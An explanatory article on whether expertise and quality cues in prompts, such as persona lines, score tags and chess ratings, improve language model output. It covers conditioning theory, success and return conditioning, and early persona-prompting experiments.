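# Effects of expertise and quality cues in prompts on language model performance

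## What expertise and quality cues are

A quality cue is text or a label in a language model's input that states how good the output should be, or how skilled its author is, without adding information about the task. Examples are the sentence "You are a world-class physics expert", the tag "10/10" above a computer program that the model has yet to write, and a player's rating at the head of a chess game. People add such cues hoping for better output, and the large AI companies encourage them to. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a test of such prompts, cites Google's advice to "assign a role", a template from Anthropic that reads "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggestion "You are a world-class Python developer". It is hard to establish whether the cues work, partly because "better" has several meanings and partly because a cue seldom appears by itself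 in a prompt.

### Language models, prompts and temperature

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a whole text x of n tokens as a product of these predictions:

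p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters to give the texts in the training data high probability. To generate text, software draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A prompt is whatever text the user supplies before generation starts.

Conditioning means predicting output given some stated fact. Adding a cue to the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged but changes the output distribution from p(output | task) to p(output | task, cue). The demonstrators are the people and programs whose output is in the training data, such as the players whose games a chess model learned from.

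A base model is trained only to predict text. It continues a text the way such texts tend to continue, which may not be what the user wanted. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, the line "Translate French to English" followed by a French sentence. Its most common failure was to write another French sentence. They also point out that the model's distribution covers the ways any person might continue the prompt, rather than the ways one particular person would. On this view, a cue narrows the range of people who might be writing the text.

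Today's chatbots are post-trained, meaning they have had further training to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or solve tasks with checkable answers. This training already pushes them toward good answers, so their output without cues is a poor guide to what an average author would write. Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that models acquire the ability to respond to a persona during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches them to follow instructions. That seems too strong, since Reynolds and McDonell report that GPT-3 could imitate well-known figures without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may well change how reliably models respond to personas, and in what ways.

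Temperature is a setting that software applies when it draws a token. The model produces a raw score xᵢ for each candidate token i, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T falls toward zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top candidate, and as T grows, the distribution flattens. Keskar and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Australia?", to which a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney, Melbourne and other cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only candidates are Canberra at 60% and Sydney at 40%. Canberra's probability rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature has made the model much more accurate without any added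 cue, so a fair comparison of cued and uncued output has to hold temperature fixed.

### Identities, score tags and ratings

A persona prompt is a quality cue that gives the model an identity. Basil and colleagues used "You are a world-class expert in Physics", with a clause about deep knowledge of the field, and changed the subject as needed. They also tested cues for low expertise, such as "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject." The effect of a persona prompt depends on what the model already associates with its words, since developers don't usually label the correct answers in training data with phrases like "world-class expert".

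A score tag is a quality label that developers attach to training examples and set to its best value when they use the model. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of C++ programs from programming contests, each containing a competitor's slow solution and a faster one the same competitor submitted later. They timed the programs in a hardware simulator and sorted the improved solutions to each problem by speed. The fastest tenth got the tag "10/10", the next tenth "9/10", and so on. In training, the model saw the slow program, then a heading such as "Optimized Version with score 7/10", then the faster program. When the researchers used the trained model, they always set the score in the heading to 10. Because the tags rank programs only against other submissions for the same problem, a program tagged 10/10 may still be slower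 than the fastest program possible.

Rating conditioning gives a model a player's skill rating as an input, so that it predicts moves typical of that rating. The usual scale in chess is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which the expected score between two players follows. If player A has rating Rₐ and player B has rating R_b, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

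A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same value for leads of 198 to 206 points. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older page of FIDE's handbook, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables, and the two differ slightly. At 400 points, the formula gives 0.91 and the current table gives 0.92. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of players, so a rating of 2500 on the website Lichess is not equivalent to a FIDE rating of 2500.

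Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model named Allie on 91 million Lichess games. Allie treats each move as a token and predicts the next one, and the ratings of both players stand in front of the game. A separate token for every rating would have left too few games per token, and the model would have had no way to tell that 1500 is close to 1505. They therefore learned one vector for "weak" (500) and one for "strong" (3000), and blended them for a player rated k:

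e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

For a rating of 2500, γ is 0.2, so the cue is one fifth weak and four fifths strong. Such a cue specifies typical play at that level, including typical mistakes.

Some labels that look like quality cues rate the subject of a text rather than its writing. Keskar and colleagues trained their model on product reviews that included the star rating, and it learned to write reviews that matched a given rating. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. The stars rate the product, and the training data never paired them with good writing, so there is no reason to expect better prose from a five-star prompt than from a one-star prompt.

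### What travels with a cue

Much of the confusion about cues comes from prompts that change several things at once. Most often, these prompts pair a cue with an instruction that adds task content, as in "You are a world-class physicist. Work in SI units and check the dimensions of your answer." If the answers improve, the improvement may come entirely from the second sentence.

Worked examples also accompany expertise and quality cues in prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) defines few-shot prompting as giving the model a few input-output pairs for the task, and zero-shot prompting as giving none. An example written by an expert shows format and method, which the word "expert" alone does not. Reynolds and McDonell argue that examples mostly help a base model locate a task it has already learned, which is different from improving its work on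 that task.

A prompt can also affect how much room a model has to reason. A model that must give its verdict in the first token has a single pass of computation to reach it, as Reynolds and McDonell note, while a model that writes out intermediate steps can split the problem up. A persona such as "patient professor" may lengthen an answer and so indirectly add reasoning.

Repeated sampling with selection leaves the prompt unchanged. Best@k is the result of sampling k outputs and keeping the best one according to an external check. Shypula and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to speed up programs with a plain instruction and no score tag. One sample per program gave an average speedup of 1.20×, while taking eight samples and keeping the fastest program that passed every test gave 1.54×. Their best result with score tags, 5.65×, also used eight samples and a model that they had trained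 further on their data, so it can't be attributed to the tags alone. Similarly, in chess, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues gauged the strength of their Allie model without search using a configuration that has a rating of 2500 in the input but also always plays the most probable move, so its strength can't be attributed to the rating alone.

A paired comparison isolates the effect of a cue by keeping the task and settings the same and removing only the cue. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) uses this design and measures several outcomes separately, including depth of expert content, completion of procedures, unsupported real-world specifics and strict instruction following. A rough test for identifying cues works in most cases: a phrase is a cue if a competent person would still have everything needed for the task without it.

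A long persona that lists working steps is harder to classify. Take "You are a senior security engineer. First list every input that an attacker controls, then trace each one through the program." The first sentence is mostly a cue. The second is a procedure that would help a trainee just as much, so a fair test keeps it in both versions of the prompt. If the model traces attacker-controlled inputs after reading only "senior security engineer", that counts as an effect of the cue, since the prompt never supplied the step. The word "security" is task information if the user asked only for a code review, because it specifies which faults to look for, but it is redundant if the user already asked for a security review. Hu and colleagues found that longer personas reduced performance more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and that the shortest persona consistently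 reduced it least. A result for a paragraph-long persona is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the identity at its start.

The other hard case is a comment in a program stating that the code below is correct. How to classify the comment depends on who writes that code. If the model is going to write it, the comment is a quality cue. If the code is already there and the user wants the bugs found, the comment is a claim about the material under review. The claim may be false, but a sensible reviewer would give it some weight, so it belongs to the task. In a half-written file, the comment does both jobs, because it gives task information about the existing half and also describes the author whose work the model is about to continue. The wording can also change the classification. If the comment says that the code "handles empty input" rather than that it is "correct", it adds a requirement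 and is therefore an instruction.

### Four standards for "better"

A claim that a cue makes output better can mean that the cued output is

- above the model's own uncued output,
- above the average demonstrator,
- above the best demonstrator's usual level, or
- above the best single human result on record.

Comparing a model's output with and without a cue is the easiest comparison to run, and the one that most studies of prompts report. Its result doesn't determine the results of the other comparisons. A weak model can improve a good deal with a cue and still do worse than the average person it learned from, while a strong model may do better than that person without a cue.

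Average and best human performance can differ widely. In the data of Shypula and colleagues, individual programmers' edits in the test set made programs 3.66× faster on average, while the fastest human submissions for each problem averaged 9.56×. A model that reached 5× would be well above the average programmer but far below the best submissions. Their fastest model reached 9.64× when they drew 40 samples per program and kept the best, less than 1% above the best human result. Because these figures are averages over problems, the model did not necessarily beat the best human on each one. The result also isn't evidence that quality cues help, because this model was a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on extra synthetic programs, and they used score tags with a different model.

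For the best demonstrator's usual level there is a formal definition. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k demonstrators f₁ to f_k and a model f̂ trained to imitate their pooled output. Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns over a set of test inputs. Transcendence, their name for a model outperforming every demonstrator it was trained on, is the case where

R(f̂) > max over i of R(fᵢ)

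Because R is an average, a model has to beat only the best demonstrator's average performance. In chess, this means earning a higher rating than any player in the training data. A player rated 1500 occasionally plays a game far above that level, and a model can be rated well over 1500 without ever matching that game. Arguments over whether imitation can take AI systems past human ability often depend on whether the speaker means beating the best demonstrator's average performance or their best single performance.

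### Where the practice came from

Researchers steered language models with labels in the input before they did so with carefully worded prompts. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. They trained it on 140 GB of text with "control codes" attached, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text given its code c, so a user could choose a code and get text of that kind. Most of the codes named a source, a style or a task, and none graded the writing. But the method doesn't depend on what the label stands for, and Zhang, Jacob and colleagues cite CTRL as the framework for the ratings in Allie.

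The use of grades as labels came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial from a numerical reward. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) looked for a way to learn by imitation when no expert examples exist. They reasoned that a mediocre attempt is a good example of how to get a mediocre result. They trained a policy π(a | s, Z), which predicts the action a from the situation s and a value Z. In the simplest version, Z is the total reward that followed the action. They then set Z high, let the policy act, labelled the new attempts with the rewards they earned, and trained again. Training on actions labelled with the reward that followed, then asking for a high reward, is called return conditioning. A simpler relative, success conditioning, imitates only the actions from successful attempts. Kumar and colleagues credit Schmidhuber, and Srivastava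 and colleagues, with closely related work at the same time. They reported that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods. They also had to design the network so that Z would affect its predictions, because a model may learn to predict without using a label. Shypula and colleagues name later work in this line as one inspiration for their score tags.

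Expert framing in ordinary prose followed with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell described a prompt in which an "Expert Generator" finds the person best qualified to answer a question. Asked what humanity should do to keep artificial general intelligence aligned, GPT-3 named Elon Musk as the expert. Reynolds and McDonell measured performance on only one task, French-to-English translation, using a prompt that said "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, this prompt scored 26.5 on a smaller GPT-3 model and 32.9 on a larger one. Their reproduction of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 15.9 and 18.7, while a prompt with only the names of the two languages and a colon scored 23.5 and 33.3. When GPT-3 failed under OpenAI's prompt, it often had not attempted a translation at all. Most of the gain came from making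 the task clear, and the expert wording added three points on the smaller model and nothing on the larger one.

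## When conditioning on quality should raise quality

A base model learns how texts continue, and the start of a text often carries information about how good the rest will be. If good solutions in the training data tended to follow a certain phrase, a model that has picked up the pattern should write better solutions after that phrase. This is the basic argument for quality cues, and it needs five premises:

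1. The training data vary in quality.
2. The cue went with higher quality in those data.
3. The model learned that link.
4. The model can produce the better output.
5. Later training has not already selected the better output.

Conditioning on quality can't raise quality if the training data are all equally good. A chess model trained only on games between players rated 2500 to 2550 would gain almost nothing from a rating in its input.

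A cue may also have been unrelated to quality in the training data, or associated with low quality. A web page that opens by calling its author a world-class expert may well be an advertisement, and specialists who write for each other rarely state their expertise. If weak authors used the phrase "world-class expert" more often than strong ones, a model that learned the data perfectly would write worse after seeing it in a prompt.

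Even a reliable label has no effect if the model has not learned to use it. In that case, cues for high and low quality should produce about the same output. A label is easiest to ignore when the rest of the input carries the same information. Thirty moves into a chess game, for example, the moves show roughly how strong the players are. To keep their network from ignoring the target reward, Kumar and colleagues multiplied its intermediate layers by an encoding of the target, which worked substantially better than simply adding the target to the inputs.

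A lack of ability looks different because the prompt still changes the output. A small model asked for a world-class proof may write with a mathematician's vocabulary and confidence but include a false lemma.

Finally, post-training may have already made the model write as well as it would with a high-quality cue. Adding that cue then has no effect, but a low-quality cue may still make the output worse, since the model can write badly but doesn't by default. This is a good reason to include low-quality cues in an experiment, because a null result for "expert" alone could mean either that the model ignores the cue or that it already writes like an expert.

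### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose three kinds of author wrote the training texts for some task, and a base model reproduces the mixture. For each new text, the model in effect samples a kind of author in proportion to its share of those texts, then writes as that author would.

| Author | Share of texts | Success rate | How often their texts carry the cue | Share among texts with the cue |
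|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 0.2 | 10% | 35% |
| Competent | 30% | 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Expert | 10% | 0.9 | 50% | 29% |

Without a cue, the model succeeds at the average rate of the authors:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

A perfect cue, which appears on every expert text and no others, raises this to 90% rather than 100%, because the model also imitates the 10% of cases in which experts fail.

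The cue in the table is more realistic. Half of the expert texts carry it, but so do some of the others, and novices wrote most of the data. Bayes' rule gives

P(success | cue) = (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.087 / 0.17 ≈ 0.51

So a cue that experts use five times as often as novices raises the success rate from 36% to 51%, well short of 90%, because more than two thirds of the texts with the cue still come from non-experts.

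Only the ratios between the cue rates matter here. Rates of 1%, 2% and 5% also give 51%, although the model would have fewer examples to learn from. If all three groups use the cue equally often, the success rate stays at 36%. If novices use it most, at rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, the success rate falls to 27%.

The effect of a cue also depends on the rest of the prompt, which may already contain a lot of evidence about the author. Suppose the question is worded as a specialist would word it, and that of the texts that begin this way, 20% are by novices, 30% by competent authors and 50% by experts. The model then succeeds 64% of the time without a cue and 78% of the time with the imperfect cue. The gain from the imperfect cue falls only slightly, from 15 points to 14, but the gain from a perfect cue falls from 54 points to 26.

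A model that developers have already tuned to write only as the experts do succeeds 90% of the time with or without the cue.

### Conditioning on success itself

A cue about the author is an indirect guide to quality. The most direct label would record whether each attempt succeeded. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) gives an exact theory of what a model gains from imitating only successful attempts, which is called success conditioning. The theory doesn't cover phrases that users type into prompts, but it gives the best case to compare them with.

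Call the policy that produced the data π₀, so that π₀(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. In text, the situation is everything written so far and the action is the next token. Every attempt ends in success or failure. The success-conditioned policy is

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, the attempt succeeded)

Let Q(s, a) be the probability of eventual success after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) the probability of success averaged over the actions that π₀ takes there. Bayes' rule then gives

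π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Conditioning on success doubles the probability of an action that leads to success twice as often as average, and reduces the probability of an action that never leads to success to zero.

How much this helps depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures that with a quantity called action-influence, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean:

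I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))², with a drawn from π₀

It is zero if all the actions that π₀ takes are equally good, or if π₀ always takes the same one.

Russo then shows that π₊ solves an optimisation problem of a familiar kind. Trust-region methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, look for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one, because estimates based on the current policy's data become unreliable further away. The designer normally chooses the distance and how to measure it. Success conditioning fixes both. It maximises

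L(π) = Σₛ d(s) · A(s, π)

subject to

Σₛ d₊(s) · χ²(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) · I(s)

Here A(s, π) is the change in the probability of success from drawing one action from π in situation s and then going back to π₀. The weight d(s) is the expected number of visits to s under π₀, and d₊(s) is the same number among successful attempts. The chi-squared divergence measures how far one distribution P has moved from another, Q₀:

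χ²(P ‖ Q₀) = Σₓ (P(x) − Q₀(x))² / Q₀(x)

Because of the division by Q₀, adding probability to a rare action increases the sum much more than adding the same amount to a common one. Raising an action from 40% to 50% contributes 0.025, while raising one from 0.1% to 10.1% contributes 10. Success conditioning therefore stays close to the behavior already in the data, and the data determine how far it can move from that behavior.

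The main result is an equality that holds in every situation s:

A(s, π₊) / V(s) = χ²(π₊(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)) = I(s)

The relative improvement, the distance moved and the action-influence are the same number.

Russo's example shows how small the action-influence can be. A player chooses between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and has so far used each half the time, for a success rate of 0.5. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the first machine and 50.5% from the second, so the success-conditioned policy uses them in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which is also the relative gain. The gain is this small because the player can infer almost nothing from a success about which machine produced it. Always using the second machine would give a success rate of 0.505, so the policy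 closes 1% of the gap.

The mixture of authors gives a larger effect. If the choice of author is the only action, conditioning on success changes the shares from 60%, 30% and 10% to 33%, 42% and 25%, and raises the success rate from 36% to 50%. The relative gain (0.14/0.36), the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are all 0.39. The imperfect expert cue did slightly better, at 51%. It can do better because success is weak evidence of expertise, as there are many novices and they succeed a fifth of the time.

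### Why exact conditioning cannot do harm

The reason is short. Under π₊, the average of Q in a given situation is the average of Q² under π₀ divided by the average of Q, which equals

mean of Q + (variance of Q) / (mean of Q)

A variance can't be negative, so the new average is never below the old one. This covers changing a single action and then returning to the old policy. Russo extends the result to the whole attempt with a standard dynamic programming argument. If one improved action followed by the old behaviour is at least as good as the old behaviour throughout, then so are two improved actions, three, and so on. When success conditioning fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged.

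The result is stronger for text than for slot machines. A slot machine pays out at random after the player has chosen it, but no further chance enters once the software has drawn a token. If success depends only on the finished text, as with a correct answer to a sum, then exact conditioning on success at every token reproduces the distribution of successful texts, so the success rate is 100%.

No real model conditions exactly on success. That would require calculating, at each token, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer, which for a hard problem can take as much skill as solving it. A model trained on successful examples learns an approximation. Russo shows that, for text, the success rate of such a model π̂ differs from that of π₊ by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the extra prediction loss on successful texts, summed over all tokens. Because the loss is summed, the bound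 is weak for long outputs. An extra loss of 0.001 per token (in natural-log units) over 500 tokens gives Δ = 0.5, which allows the success rate to be off by 50 percentage points.

The guarantee also needs the label to be success itself. Any other label is what Russo calls a proxy, and its effect relative to conditioning on true success is

gain from the proxy / gain from true success = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

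Ĩ is the action-influence computed for the proxy, so the first factor measures how sharply the label separates actions, relative to how sharply success separates them. The second factor is the correlation, across actions, between leading to the label and leading to success. For the expert cue in the illustration, the factors are 1.12 and 0.97, and their product is 1.08, which is why the cue slightly outperformed the success label. For the boastful novices, the correlation is negative, so the gain is negative too.

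This formula applies to quality cues if the model has learned exactly how the cue and the text are related. A loosely worded cue may greatly change the tone, length and vocabulary of the output yet have a correlation with correctness near zero. This limits a diagnostic that Russo proposes for models trained on their own successes, which uses the distance between the old and new policies to estimate the improvement without any new trials. That distance cannot be used to estimate the improvement from a persona prompt, because the prompt may change the output substantially in ways unrelated to success.

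### Repeated rounds and later training

One round of success conditioning makes only a cautious change to the policy, but developers can repeat the process of sampling from the model, keeping the successes and training on them. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, this converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took.

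It can take many rounds. With the two slot machines, each exact round multiplies the odds in favour of the better machine by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the player needs 230 rounds to reach the point of using that machine 99% of the time. For problems with a single choice, the number of rounds in Brun and Sun's bound grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining shortfall. For problems with many steps in which later rewards count for less, their bound grows as 1/εᵖ, and p may be arbitrarily large, whereas standard planning methods need on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and typical problems may take fewer rounds.

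An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero through every round. A language model gives every token some probability, but a correct proof that it would write once in a trillion attempts will in practice never appear among the samples, so repetition can't make it more likely. A cue has a similar limit, because one exact round multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V(s). Where the average success rate is 36%, no action can become more than 2.8 times as likely.

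Repetition also shows that the fifth premise fails gradually. In the mixture of authors, where choosing the author is again the only action, five successive rounds raise the success rate from 36% to 50%, 64%, 74%, 80% and 84%. A perfect expert cue would add 54 points before the first round but only 6 after the fifth.

Developers do something close to this. Russo describes training on highly rated outputs as a core part of today's post-training, and mentions reasoning models trained on their own worked solutions that reached correct answers. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward has a similar effect. Russo shows that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, is success conditioning with fresh samples after every small update. Long training on checkable problems has therefore already shifted a model in the direction that a "correct answer" label would, at least on similar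 problems. On tasks that developers couldn't check or didn't think of, more of the original mixture may remain, so a cue may have a larger effect.

### Luck and rare scores

Many quality labels are numbers, such as a total reward, a profit or a count of votes. In return conditioning, asking for a high number can worsen performance.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which a model gets roughly the return it is asked for, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the data exactly:

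- The requested return occurs in the data with at least some probability α.
- The environment is nearly deterministic: an action leads to anything other than its usual result with probability at most ε.
- The request stays consistent, so that after a reward of 1 the model asks for 1 less from then on.

If an attempt has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the request is then at most

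ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

With ε = 0, the model delivers exactly the return the user requests, so its policy is optimal if the user requests the best achievable return. But even a small ε can cause a large shortfall when the requested return is rare. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01 it is 10.2, which exceeds the possible range and so guarantees nothing.

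Two of their examples show what goes wrong. In one, a safe action always returns 0.99, while a gamble returns 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise (the figures are one instance of their general case). The data contain each action equally often, so plain imitation gets an average return of 0.50. A user who asks for a return of 1 gets a model that always gambles, because only the gamble ever returns 1. Its average return is then 0.01, whereas asking for 0.99 would have made it always choose the safe action.

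In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' other example, no choice of request produces the best policy. A good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, and a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the rest. Each action accounts for half of all successes, so a model conditioned on success takes the bad action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure because they compare it with the best possible policy, which always takes the good action and succeeds 99% of the time. But it is still an improvement on the 2% success rate in the original data, as Russo's theorem requires. The example with the safe action and the gamble is different because the label "earned exactly 1" was a proxy for a high average and favored the action with the lower average.

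More data doesn't fix this. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a game with three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5, and the third is a gamble with different stakes. A model asked for a return of 1 takes the first action two thirds of the time and the second one third, for an average of −0.17, no matter how many games it was trained on. This happens because the examples labelled 1 include the second action's wins but not its losses.

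The same thing happened in larger games. Paster and colleagues trained on Connect Four games against an opponent who played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a player who always played in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, a return-conditioned model reached the goal in 57% of games at best. Training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them made no difference.

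To fix this, they group the training games by the player's actions, so that a game's group carries no information about chance events, and label each game with its group's average return. The same gamble then gets the same label whether or not it succeeds. A model trained on these labels reached the goal in 81% of games of 2048. In Connect Four it scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 with ordinary returns. Paster and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, a model can reliably produce a requested outcome only if that outcome carries no information about the environment's chance events.

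Russo gives an example in which raising the threshold for success first helps and then hurts. Of 100 options, 99 have an average payoff of 0.5, with most results near 0 or 1, and one has an average of 0.9, with results close to that. If success means a payoff above 0.8, the good option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical ordinary one about 30%, so success distinguishes the good option better than average payoff would. If success means a payoff above 0.99, the good option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the ordinary one 6.4%, because its payoffs vary more. Asking for better results therefore raises quality only until the standard is so high that it favors volatile options over good ones.

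The software adds no chance of its own when a model writes, so luck enters text through the label. A stock tip labelled "gained 300%" succeeded partly because of the market, and the number of votes on a forum answer depends on when its author posted it. Limited ability has the same effect. If a model can't work out the answer to a multiple-choice question, chance determines whether its guess is labelled "correct". In chess, the label "White won" depends partly on the opponent's mistakes. A player's rating avoids most of this problem because it summarises many earlier games, so it gives little information about whether the opponent blundered in this one.

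Rare labels cause problems even in deterministic settings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem with two branches. The better branch has a higher maximum score, but the policy that produced the data seldom took the right actions there, so scores below about half the maximum came mostly from the worse branch. Requesting such a score therefore leads the model to the worse branch. Only a request for more than about half the maximum makes the better branch more likely, and seeing even one score that high takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts or more, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion attempts. Their general bound for limited data is proportional to 1/α, and the part of it that comes from the limited sample shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data.

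The alternative is to discard the poor examples and imitate the rest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues get similar guarantees for this method. The one real difference they see is that a model trained with labels can also learn from the poor attempts, which still show how the environment responds, but it has to learn a more complicated function. In their experiments, return conditioning did well on a robot-hand task with 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations. On most of the other datasets, methods that estimate the value of individual actions did better, partly because return conditioning can't in general combine the good parts of different attempts.

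### Computed labels and typed claims

Score tags and chess ratings come from a procedure, such as timing a program or tallying game results, that applies the same rule to every example. A slow program can't get a 10/10 just because its author thinks well of it. The developer knows how often each label occurs, and the label appears in the same place and format during use as in training. Such labels satisfy the second premise nearly by construction. The remaining questions are whether the model learned the label, whether luck affected the label, and whether the label measures what the user wants, since a fast program may be unreadable and a correct answer may rest on bad reasoning.

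A novice can type "You are a world-class expert" as easily as an expert can. Papers by experts also don't begin by telling the writer that he is an expert, so a base model given the phrase could reasonably continue the text as a page of prompt templates or a piece of fiction. A post-trained model's response to the phrase depends on what the developers rewarded in conversations that contained it, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

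Some cues lie in between because a user can copy them into a prompt, but in the training data they usually appeared only after an outsider had checked something. Examples are the name of a selective journal and a badge that a forum gives after checking someone's credentials. These cues should carry more information about quality than self-description does. They are also associated with particular subjects and house styles, so a test would have to separate the effect of the check from the effect of the genre.

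In the illustration, three cue rates were enough to predict the result. People who write persona prompts don't know the corresponding rates for their wording, or how far later training has overridden them, so they can only find out whether a prompt helps by testing it.

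## Expert personas on questions with one correct answer

Persona prompts are simplest to test on questions with one correct answer. Researchers ask the same questions with and without the persona and count the correct answers, so they don't have to judge whether more polished prose is also better.

The first experiments reported large gains in accuracy. Later ones, with more personas and stricter controls, mostly found small gains, no effect or losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what else the persona prompts contained and how researchers extracted the answers from the models' output.

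### Early gains from role-play

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested role prompts with GPT-3.5 on twelve sets of reasoning problems. Their prompt was a short scripted conversation. The user told the model that it was an excellent math teacher who always taught problems correctly, and that the user was one of its students. The model welcomed the student in a scripted reply, and the user then asked the actual question. Kong and colleagues had sampled several replies beforehand and kept the one that seemed most in character. They compared accuracy with this conversation and with the question alone, both at temperature zero.

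Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve sets and hardly changed on the other two, where it was already above 97%. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options, and from 75.3% to 83.8% on SVAMP, a set of easier arithmetic problems. The largest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2%, was on a task in which the model has to join the last letters of several words.

That last result has little to do with expertise. GPT-3.5 answered the letter task immediately without a role, but went through the words one at a time when given one. Kong and colleagues concluded that role-play indirectly gets the model to write out its steps. The gains were between 29 and 60 points on the three of twelve tasks where GPT-3.5 didn't write out steps by default. On two of those three, the instruction "Let's think step by step" did better than the role.

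The prompts for these tasks also contained more than a cue. For a task about tracking objects that people swap, the role was a recorder who writes down every exchange and reports what each player ends up with, which is a good procedure for solving the task.

AQuA is a better test, because GPT-3.5 already wrote out its steps on those questions and the step-by-step instruction added only 0.4 points. Kong and colleagues also compared eight roles on AQuA and SVAMP, using the same conversational format.

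| Role | AQuA (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Math teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Math rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The farmer prompt did about as well as the mathematician prompt, with a difference of one question out of the 254 in AQuA's test set. Most of the gain over asking the question alone must therefore come from something the two prompts share, such as the conversational opening.

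A comparison of wordings for the math teacher persona supports this. The one-line version, "From now on, you are a math teacher", scored 57.1%. Adding praise and a student raised the score to 60.2%, and adding the model's welcoming reply raised it to 61.4%. Appending one more sentence to that reply, a cheerful invitation to explore the world of mathematics, raised it to 63.8%. That sentence adds no expertise, yet the model answered six more questions correctly with it. With a test set this small, differences of that size can easily be luck.

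Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, an open model tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, on questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Each prompt ended by asking which answer the model would choose if it were a certain person. The researchers took whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability as the next token, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. On average, it scored highest when answering as an expert in the question's exact subject, lower as an expert in a neighboring subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one. This order held in all four of MMLU's subject groups.

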